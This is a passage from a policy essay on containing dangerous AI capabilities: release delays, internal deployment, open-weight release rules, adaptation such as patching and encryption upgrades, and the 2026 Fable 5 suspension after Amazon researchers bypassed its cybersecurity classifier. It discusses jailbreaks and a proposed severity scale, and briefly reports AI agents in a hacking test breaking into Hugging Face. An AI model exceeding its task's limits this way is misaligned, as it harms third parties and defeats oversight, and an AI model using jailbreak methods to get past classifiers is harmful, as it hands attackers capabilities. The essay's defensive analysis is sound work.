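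Of the three, the pause in releases is most relevant to a dangerous capability that already exists. Anthropic held back a finished model because the safeguard meant to stop people from misusing it wasn't ready. The training delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, so there is nothing to contain, but it comes at the only point when a developer can still filter the training data or reserve part of the model for dangerous knowledge. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic is working on its pretraining data during the delay, but to improve alignment. Nothing in Amodei's stated reasons suggests that the next model will know less about weapons or hacking.

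### Delay as containment

A delay by itself only contains a dangerous capability. When it ends, the model can do everything it could do before, and the public faces the same risk it would have faced earlier. On this argument, a delay becomes part of a remedy only if the developer names specific work in advance and finishes it before release. The finished work is the remedy, and the delay protects people until it is done.

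The work also has to address the problem that caused the delay. Mathur reports that Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun moving over 100 additional employees to safety projects. The security fixes and restricted clusters make the weights harder to steal. They wouldn't help against jailbreaks, so they couldn't justify ending a pause that Anthropic began because of weak classifiers. To end such a pause, Anthropic would need to show that a particular version of the classifier had withstood a stated amount of testing.

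Critics doubt that anyone outside Anthropic could verify the training delay. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

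These are fair objections, but there is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic mentioned it in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October, and Tech Trenches concedes that the legal risk of making a false statement there makes it likely that something was delayed. The prospectus can't show whether the work done during the delay was good enough. A developer could answer that objection by publishing, at the start of a delay, the condition for ending it, and letting an outside tester decide whether the developer has met it.

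### Time for others to prepare

Contrary to the assumption so far, a delay can reduce risk even if the developer does nothing, because other people can use the time. Software companies can patch flaws, hospitals can make backups, and governments can decide whom to call in an emergency. Some of this would happen without anyone specifying it in advance, so a strict rule that delay counts for nothing until the developer finishes a named task would miss this benefit.

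If a developer holds back a model and says nothing, the delay helps almost nobody outside the company, because people can't prepare for something they don't know about. The delay works better when the developer tells at least those who run the systems at risk what kind of attack the model makes easier and roughly when the model will be available. They rarely need the exploits themselves, unless the flaws are in their own software.

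Competition limits how much time any one company can give defenders. Amodei writes that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If a rival releases a similar model in March, defenders gain little from Anthropic holding its own back until June. The time may also be getting shorter. WPXI reports an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A rival that sped up as much would close a given gap in half the time.

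This is partly why Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require delays. He argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that developers need to slow down enough to steer it safely. He suggests that regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Every company would then wait for the same specified work, so none would lose its lead by waiting. The rule would bind only companies in the regulator's jurisdiction, so Chinese developers could still release first unless their government adopted a similar one.

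### Staff and agents inside the company

Delaying a model's release rarely restricts its use inside the company that built it. Engineers test the model and use it to write code, and agents based on it may work for hours with little supervision. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking part in a test of hacking skill had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the previous month. No customer was involved, so delaying the model's public release would not have prevented the attack.

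A model may also have fewer safeguards inside the company. Testers switch the classifiers off to measure the underlying capability, which gives them the same access as a vetted outsider in the highest tier, often without anyone calling it a release. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard doesn't cover insiders with access to the systems that process the weights.

Developers have begun to treat internal use as a separate stage with its own safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, recommends isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse after public release. For similar reasons, Anthropic decided to limit its own staff's use of a frontier model. It has also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access", which lets outsiders see how the company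 uses a model it hasn't released.

Another concern is that developers use new models to build the next ones. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model this way, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days for a much more capable model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait and can start once Anthropic approves the model for internal use. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. Some projects will be hard to classify, because a tool that finds flaws in a model's training can also be used to make the next model stronger.

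A company that says it has "withheld" a model should therefore say from whom, since hundreds of employees and thousands of agents may use a model every day even if it is not available to the public.

### Weights that anyone can download

Vetting, monitoring and account bans work only if the developer keeps the weights private. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for publishing its models' weights, released a policy in December 2026 that addresses this. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will judge the downloadable version of a model separately from the online service, so it may approve a model for its website but refuse to publish the weights.

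The filters on DeepSeek's website don't necessarily come with the download. When DeepSeek tests a model it may publish, it therefore turns off the model's online safeguards, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model that seems harmless on the website because a filter catches its worst answers could do badly in this test. That result would reflect a real risk, because anyone who downloaded the model could run it without the filter.

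Even this test could understate the danger, because the model may still refuse some requests, and someone with the weights can train it further to stop refusing. Che and colleagues recovered unlearned knowledge with brief retraining, and refusals are not obviously harder to undo. A developer that wants to know what the released model can do should try to remove its refusals before testing it.

DeepSeek's release conditions depend on how a model compares with others in four areas: hacking, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. If the model is weaker in an area than the strongest open-weight model already available, DeepSeek can publish it. If it is as strong or stronger, the company requires further analysis, mitigation and approval. If it reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek won't publish the weights without documented evidence that the model stays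 safely below the company's "red lines". According to the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says those red lines rest mainly on expert judgement, so outsiders may find it hard to tell how close a model is to them.

Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable, because publishing a weaker model gives attackers little that they don't already have. But the comparison becomes more permissive over time. Suppose a company publishes a model slightly stronger than any other open-weight model. That model becomes the new standard, and the next developer can publish something almost as dangerous in the lowest tier. After several such releases, the strongest downloadable model could be far more dangerous than the first, although each release added only a little. Anthropic avoids this by comparing its models with the tools attackers had in 2023.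 With a fixed date, though, a company may end up withholding a capability that anyone can already download elsewhere.

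## Repairing the systems the capability threatens

Vetting and delay hold a capability back only until someone else has it. Another approach is to leave the model unchanged and make its skill less harmful by changing the targets. Software companies can patch the programs the model can break into, makers of synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, and website operators can replace encryption the model has weakened.

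In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability, given how widely it has spread. They meant it to complement controls on developers, which become less practical as more companies can build advanced models and which also obstruct useful work. Their framework distinguishes avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage afterward. If criminals planned to lock up a hospital's computers for ransom, the threat of prosecution might deter them (avoidance), patched software could keep them out (defense), and good backups would let the hospital recover (remedy).

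In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should use the period before a new AI capability becomes widely available to prepare for it. She calls this period an "adaptation buffer". The first model with a new capability is usually expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly, and Toner argues that keeping the capability in a few hands permanently would take increasingly intrusive controls.

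That period now looks short, because Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. In a joint statement on 2 December 2026, the NSA (the US agency for codebreaking and protecting classified systems) and two other government bodies called widespread use of advanced AI, including by criminals and adversaries, "inevitable". Adaptation can therefore be a remedy only where repairs take less time than the capability takes to spread.

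### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put this idea into practice in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders Claude Mythos Preview before attackers had a comparable model. The defenders had exclusive access to the capability for roughly two months, until the company released Fable 5 to the public in June with classifiers that passed hacking requests to a weaker model.

Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer this level of capability to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough. It made the release conditional on the classifiers, and the repairs were far from complete when Fable 5 came out.

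Progress on the repairs is easy to overstate, because the numbers of flaws found, confirmed and patched differ. After a model reports a flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, check that an attacker could use it, and discard duplicates. Anthropic's search of Firefox led to far more reports than security fixes, so the number of reports would have been a poor measure of how much safer the browser became.

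Mythos Preview found flaws in open-source software much faster than people fixed them. In April, maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws it had found. By November, Anthropic knew of 629 patches for 5,087 reported flaws. That is progress, but it leaves 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch, and the model may have found others that were not reported. Even if all 629 patches arrived in the seven months after April, that would be about 90 a month, and clearing the backlog at that rate would take another four years with no new reports. Maintainers may speed up, and Anthropic may not hear of every patch.

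Only the last of the three numbers measures protection. A flaw that has been found and confirmed remains just as easy to exploit until the maintainer fixes it and users install the fix. Reporting it may slightly increase the risk, because more people then know about it and the report could be stolen. A clearinghouse like the one in the June executive order on frontier models could spare maintainers duplicate reports, but they would still have to write and test the fixes.

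A published patch also helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program and work out what the maintainer corrected. All of Mythos Preview's Firefox exploits targeted flaws that Mozilla had already fixed. A model this good at exploiting known flaws shortens the time users have to install an update.

### Flaws that nobody has found yet

If maintainers patched every flaw on Anthropic's list, the software would still contain the flaws that Mythos Preview had missed. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and their method gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose two models search the same program independently. One finds a flaws, the other finds b, and m flaws appear on both lists. The estimated total is

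total ≈ (a × b) / m

In a hypothetical example, if the first model found 40 flaws, the second found 50, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100. The two models would have found 70 different flaws, leaving about 30 still to be found. The true total would probably be higher, because models tend to find the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones.

A large overlap in the flaws found would suggest that few remain undiscovered, but also that an attacker with a similar model would find those still unpatched. An embargo on the details protects unpatched software only while nobody else finds the same flaws, and each release of a capable model makes it more likely that someone will.

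Defenders have one lasting advantage because they can search new code for flaws before releasing it. If companies did this routinely with models as good as the attackers', fewer flaws would reach the public. That would protect people better than one large round of repairs, but companies would have to keep paying for it and move to stronger models as attackers did.

### The encryption warning of 2 December 2026

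The repair problem is larger for encryption, because a few mathematical methods protect most of the internet. On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Governments had been urging this for years. The NSA's new reason was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", according to the press release quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026).

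The NSA didn't say which systems. Later that day Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the government's guidance, as listed in ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Some versions of their statement also included SpaceX, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times.

The timing caused confusion, because Anthropic had published a different cryptographic discovery two days earlier. An internal version of Claude had found a theoretical quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that a review group of leading cryptographers found the attack came nowhere near breaking either standard, and that three accompanying papers supported the security of this kind of encryption. According to Hindustan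 Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a US official said the NSA's warning concerned something else.

Officials also seemed to disagree about the urgency. The NSA described "a significant threat" in its press release, but said in a joint statement with the White House cyber office and CISA the same day that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Reuters could not reconcile the two statements. British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery and also saw no immediate threat, according to a report collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, called the matter urgent and advised people to assume that it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main methods of public-key encryption on today's web.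 Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories.

The two official statements could both be accurate, because cryptographers call a method "broken" well before anyone can use the attack. The best publicly known attack on a good 256-bit elliptic curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years to finish. Suppose a model found an attack needing 2¹⁰⁰ steps. That attack would be 268 million times faster and would alarm any cryptographer, but the same machine would still need about 40,000 years. Officials could reasonably call that significant but not immediate, and want everyone to switch methods before somebody improved the attack.

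Outsiders tried to work out the target from the NSA's wording. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed, partly because the NSA still accepted larger curves and RSA for some purposes. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified the larger curve and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. The same choices would have appeared with or without a new attack, which considerably weakens Valsorda's inference. Bruce Schneier later added to his post that a reliable source had told him P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. That is stronger evidence than the wording, but it comes from one unnamed person.

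In the newest official statement, on 3 December, the US standards agency NIST said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon bring forward the dates for retiring older standards. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST named no algorithms and apparently addressed only the research that Anthropic had published. As of 4 December, the public still didn't know what the companies had found.

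### A finding can outlive the embargo on the model

Once a model finds an attack on encryption and somebody writes it down, other people can use the attack without that model. The attack would still work if the model were deleted, and stronger classifiers would not stop someone who already had the method. A thief could also steal the method from a laboratory without taking any weights.

Other models may make the same discovery. The government spoke of AI companies in the plural, so more than one had reported discoveries, although it didn't say whether they had found the same thing. According to a report cited in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, recently told staff to stop using its models to attack encryption because he feared a breakthrough that could "melt the internet". His instruction makes an accidental disclosure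 by OpenAI less likely, but it doesn't bind other companies, and it means OpenAI's staff won't find weaknesses early enough to warn people.

Replacing elliptic-curve encryption protects a system from attacks on elliptic curves, no matter which person or model finds them. In this respect replacement is more complete than a patch, which usually closes a single hole. But the new methods may have their own weaknesses. Schneier was surprised by the NSA's urgency partly because the post-quantum algorithms are relatively new. Claude Mythos had already found an attack on HAWK, another candidate for standardisation, and NIST dropped it, according to Information Age's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*.

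Organisations may therefore have to change algorithms more than once. Cryptographic agility is the ability to do this without rebuilding a product. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats it as a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm.

### Equipment and secrets that no update can reach

Some devices are hard to change even when a good replacement exists. Many contain a hardware root of trust, which checks whether the device's software is genuine. If its verification method is fixed in the chip, a software update can't replace it, and an attacker who could forge the old signatures could make malicious software look like an official update. The NSA singled out these components as particularly hard to update and advised operators to plan for new hardware where necessary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate”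 Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*.

CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that "cannot be remediated immediately". The phrase implies that isolation is a stopgap and replacement is the remedy, much as CERT/CC treats a mitigation as something to use until the fix is ready. Replacement could take a long time. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a separate executive order, also from June, gives agencies until 2030 to protect the encryption keys of their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. An AI company's lead of 6 to 12 months covers only a small part of that period.

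Replacement also comes too late for messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. Michele Mosca, a cryptographer, proposed a simple test for this. If information must stay secret for x years, and the switch to new encryption will take y years, then it is safe only if

x + y < z

where z is the number of years before someone can break the old encryption. A clinic that must keep records private for 20 years and needs nine years to switch is relying on the old method to hold for 29 years. It can protect future records sooner by hurrying, but it can't call back the copies already taken.

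Rushing upgrades has its own risks. Soghoian worries about a rushed version of the year 2000 preparations, for which companies had years to plan and test their changes. A badly managed upgrade could take a hospital or payment system offline even without an attacker. This is a good reason to tell operators as early as is safe which algorithms are affected, so that they can start with the most exposed systems.

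### Biology

Making people immune to a new pathogen takes longer than installing a software update. Researchers may need months to develop a vaccine, and manufacturers and clinics then need more time to produce and deliver it. Governments can also prepare through measures such as stockpiling protective equipment or improving ventilation. These measures work against many pathogens, including natural ones, and reduce the damage from an outbreak, but they leave most people susceptible.

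Screening orders for synthetic DNA works earlier, before anyone has made a pathogen. A customer sends a genetic sequence to a company, whose software compares it with those of known pathogens and toxins. Staff review any worrying match, check who the customer is, and may refuse the order. A model's instructions for making a virus are much less useful to somebody who can't get the DNA.

Screening software can need repairs too. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that some screening programs no longer recognised the DNA coding for them. The team told the software's makers before publishing. After updates, the programs caught on average about 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to work.

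That is a large improvement, but someone who can place many orders may need only one to get through. A determined group could also look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders, or make the DNA on its own equipment. Adaptation is therefore a weaker reason to release a model with a dangerous biological capability than one with a hacking capability. A software company can test whether an exploit still works on the patched program, but nobody can safely run the equivalent test on a population.

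## The Fable 5 suspension of June 2026 and how it was lifted

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government ordered the company to withdraw it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The government lifted the order eighteen days after issuing it. By then Anthropic had added a classifier and made several promises, but it had announced no change to the model's weights.

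### One model, two products

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two products share the same model, so their underlying capability is identical.

When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5*, 2026). This fallback makes a mistaken block less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. It also gives attackers no new capabilities, because Opus 4.8 was already available to everyone.

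Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are also routine work for security professionals. Low-risk dual uses include finding flaws that other models can already find. Benign uses include debugging. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to block everything in the first two categories.

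Classifiers make mistakes near the boundary, so Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin, deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and many low-risk requests and some benign ones don't. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier Claude model.

Because attackers are rare, a classifier with a large margin can divert many more harmless requests than attacks. In a hypothetical example where one cybersecurity request in 1,000 comes from an attacker and the classifier wrongly diverts 3% of the harmless ones, it would divert about 30 harmless requests for every attack. Anthropic put the actual fallback rate at under 5% of sessions, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic Releases Frontier Mythos Model*. The company also said that outside bug hunters had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000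 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made early progress towards one.

### From Amazon's report to the order

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 soon after its release and found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the researchers' paper at Anthropic's request, says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the work took several manual steps.

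Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Herrera and Nolan. A letter from the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived shortly after 5 p.m.

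Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

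The government's stated reason was the risk of diversion, meaning that a product reaches users the exporter isn't supposed to supply. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He gave little support for this concern. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but restricted access for every foreign national, and that he didn't identify the military uses that the models made possible.

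The bypass presumably mattered because a foreign agency could sign up for the public product and obtain skills that Anthropic had reserved for its partners. That explains the order against Fable 5 better than the one against Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. But officials had doubts about those organisations too. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 new users for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

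### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly about how much the bypass unlocked. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak:

| Kind | What it unlocks | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests in the safety margin, sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to be harmful |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behaviour | Usually low to moderate severity |
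| Universal | A whole class of harmful behaviours | The most serious kind |

Anthropic considered Amazon's bypass minor because it gave access only to routine defensive work that Fable 5 blocked out of caution. Officials, however, described something close to a universal jailbreak. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

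The published evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The company reports that several weaker models found the same flaws. It also gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and says all of them produced the same demonstration. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports, from people familiar with Amazon's concerns, that those concerns centred on "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Security teams often use them to understand and fix the flaw. Mythos alarmed people because it could find several flaws and combine them into a complete attack without help, a much rarer skill than writing a proof of concept.

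According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers tested the bypass on flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. Their report is therefore weak evidence about whether the bypass could have helped someone find a new and difficult flaw, the outcome the government had most reason to fear.

Anthropic's own account also became slightly more serious. Its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* mentioned "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" but not the exploit code. Anthropic disclosed the code on 30 June, along with the finding that other models could write it.

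### What changed before Fable 5 returned

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had the weaker safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use it again, along with Anthropic's foreign employees. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. One safeguard was the list itself, which Lutnick could change at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that nobody had explained how Anthropic had addressed Amazon's concerns.

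On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic had worked with the government to train the classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

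Someone who keeps trying could still get past a safeguard that fails 1% of the time. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts with the same technique probably aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower, and 100 flagged requests from one account should attract attention. A developer that publishes a blocking rate should still say whether testers could retry.

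Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not published this verdict with the results, which limits its value as independent support. Because the verdict covers both versions, it also doesn't show that the new classifier made Fable 5 much safer.

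Several other technical claims about the remedy also depend on Anthropic:

| Claim | Support from anyone else |
|---|---|
| Other models could find the same flaws | Moussouris agrees, having read the report at Anthropic's request |
| All eight models tested wrote the same exploit demonstration | None; Anthropic ran the tests |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | None; Anthropic gives the figure without describing the test |
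| Answers that get through may be too vague to help attackers | None |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June | Some; FAR.AI found none in July, using only public techniques |

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also diverts more harmless requests, especially in routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. Moussouris had warned before the fix that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was wrong to doubt that the technique could be blocked, but right that blocking it would make the model worse for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so those that most need help will have to use the weaker model when the classifier wrongly diverts their requests.

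Requests blocked by the new classifier go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration. If so, the classifier did little to protect anyone from the reported misuse, even though it blocked the reported technique. If Anthropic underestimated the problem and the bypass gave access to Mythos-level skills, as the government claimed, the classifier protects people much more, because Opus 4.8 lacks those skills.

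Anthropic also made promises about its future behaviour. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, report from Lutnick's letter that the company had agreed to:

- look for security risks in the models and address them
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and later models
- tell the government about malicious activity

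In its announcement, Anthropic offered the government early access to new models and their safeguards, staff to work with the testers, and computing power for joint research. It also began setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

The government lifted the licence requirement, but Lutnick reserved the right to impose it again "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Such a condition is rare for a patched software flaw, but it makes sense here because the capability is still in the model's weights.

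### The draft severity scale

Part of the dispute arose because developers and governments had no common measure of how severe a jailbreak is. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of such a measure, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
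|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers can already do as much with existing tools | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

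Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon someone might use it. Assessors add the scores to assign one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Capability gain matters most because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 without further assessment. Assessors measure the gain against the tools available at the time, so the same jailbreak can become less severe as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw that would have been a serious discovery in 2021 but that every scanner now detects.

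Assessors can use their judgement to raise the calculated level but never to lower it, which makes it harder for a developer to play down a bad result. They could raise it if a jailbreak exposed one especially dangerous flaw or became worse in combination with other findings. They could also do so if no mitigation was likely soon because the jailbreak exploited "a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch".

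This last ground treats the lack of a remedy as a reason for more concern. CVSS 3.1 likewise scored a flaw slightly higher when no fix existed. Anthropic's wording could be clearer, because every jailbreak that yields dangerous help depends on a capability in the weights, which nobody can patch quickly. If that were enough, nearly every serious finding would qualify, so Anthropic probably means cases where even a new classifier couldn't block the jailbreak for some time.

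The scale would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, but it would have shown both sides that they disagreed about how much capability Amazon's bypass gave attackers. Anthropic said the bypass gave them nothing they lacked, in which case it would score zero for capability gain and stop at CJS-0, however easy it was to use. The government said it gave them Mythos-level skills, which would put it near the top of the scale. The two sides could then have settled the question by testing other models on the same tasks, though someone other than Anthropic would need to run those tests or at least check them.

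### Which problem the government considered solved

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said the administration wanted to lift the suspension once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. The new classifier met that condition, at least by Anthropic's measure. Fable 5 returned later than Mythos 5, which is consistent with the public version having to wait for its safeguard.

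The bypass can't explain everything the government did. Mythos 5 already gave its users most of what the bypass was supposed to unlock, so patching Fable 5 did nothing to make Mythos 5 safer. The patch also didn't rule out another bypass. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan describe, officials had at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could get around. No developer can provide that, as the blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The post also argues that Amazon's finding wasn't really a jailbreak, because the system had worked as intended. The government ultimately accepted the classifier, which was less than it had reportedly asked for.

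Another possibility is that the government mostly needed to regain confidence in Anthropic and its models. Lutnick cited "the diversion risks now presented" by the models in withdrawing the controls, according to FOX Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Those risks depend on who uses the models as well as on what the models can do. The list of approved organisations directly addressed the worry about Mythos 5's users, and daily meetings and CAISI's tests gave officials information they may have lacked on 12 June. Outsiders can't judge whether this confidence is well founded without the evidence behind it, and officials could lose it again even if the model hadn't changed.

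The promises suggest that Anthropic's conduct was also part of the problem. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the government's calls said Anthropic had brushed off its concerns. A source close to the company denied this, telling FOX Business that Anthropic had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about what happened before the order. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. Both accounts could be true if officials asked for the pause after the launch.

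Whatever happened on those calls, the terms of the June 30 letter are well suited to a dispute about Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic promised to look for risks and report misuse, and Commerce can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks those promises. Hiding a second bypass would break them, though the bypass itself wouldn't necessarily do so.

The government probably accepted these measures together, with the classifier mattering most for Fable 5 and the list of users mattering most for Mythos 5. Of the measures for Fable 5, only the classifier immediately addressed the reported bypass, and it is also the easiest for outsiders to test. The promises may prove more useful in the long run, because the government should learn of the next bypass earlier. Anthropic mitigated the reported bypass and the government accepted this as sufficient, but neither the classifier nor the promises reduced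 the model's hacking skill.

### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall

Anthropic objected to the order from the start, arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. This is a strong argument against such a rule, because the AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. If a government recalled every model with even a narrow jailbreak, almost none would be left on the market.

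The argument is less decisive against this order, because the government claimed that the bypass was much more serious. Suspending a model while someone checks such a claim can be reasonable, particularly when the developer can restore the service within a day. Even so, the suspension took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and fix their own flaws, while attackers could keep using other models.

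Legal scholars doubted that the government had used the right power. Most users of Fable 5 never receive the weights, and export rules have traditionally not covered remote use of American software. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but called the order "a standardless export letter based on contested technical facts". Harvard Law Review was more doubtful about treating a user's access as an export, and noted that a lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same objection.

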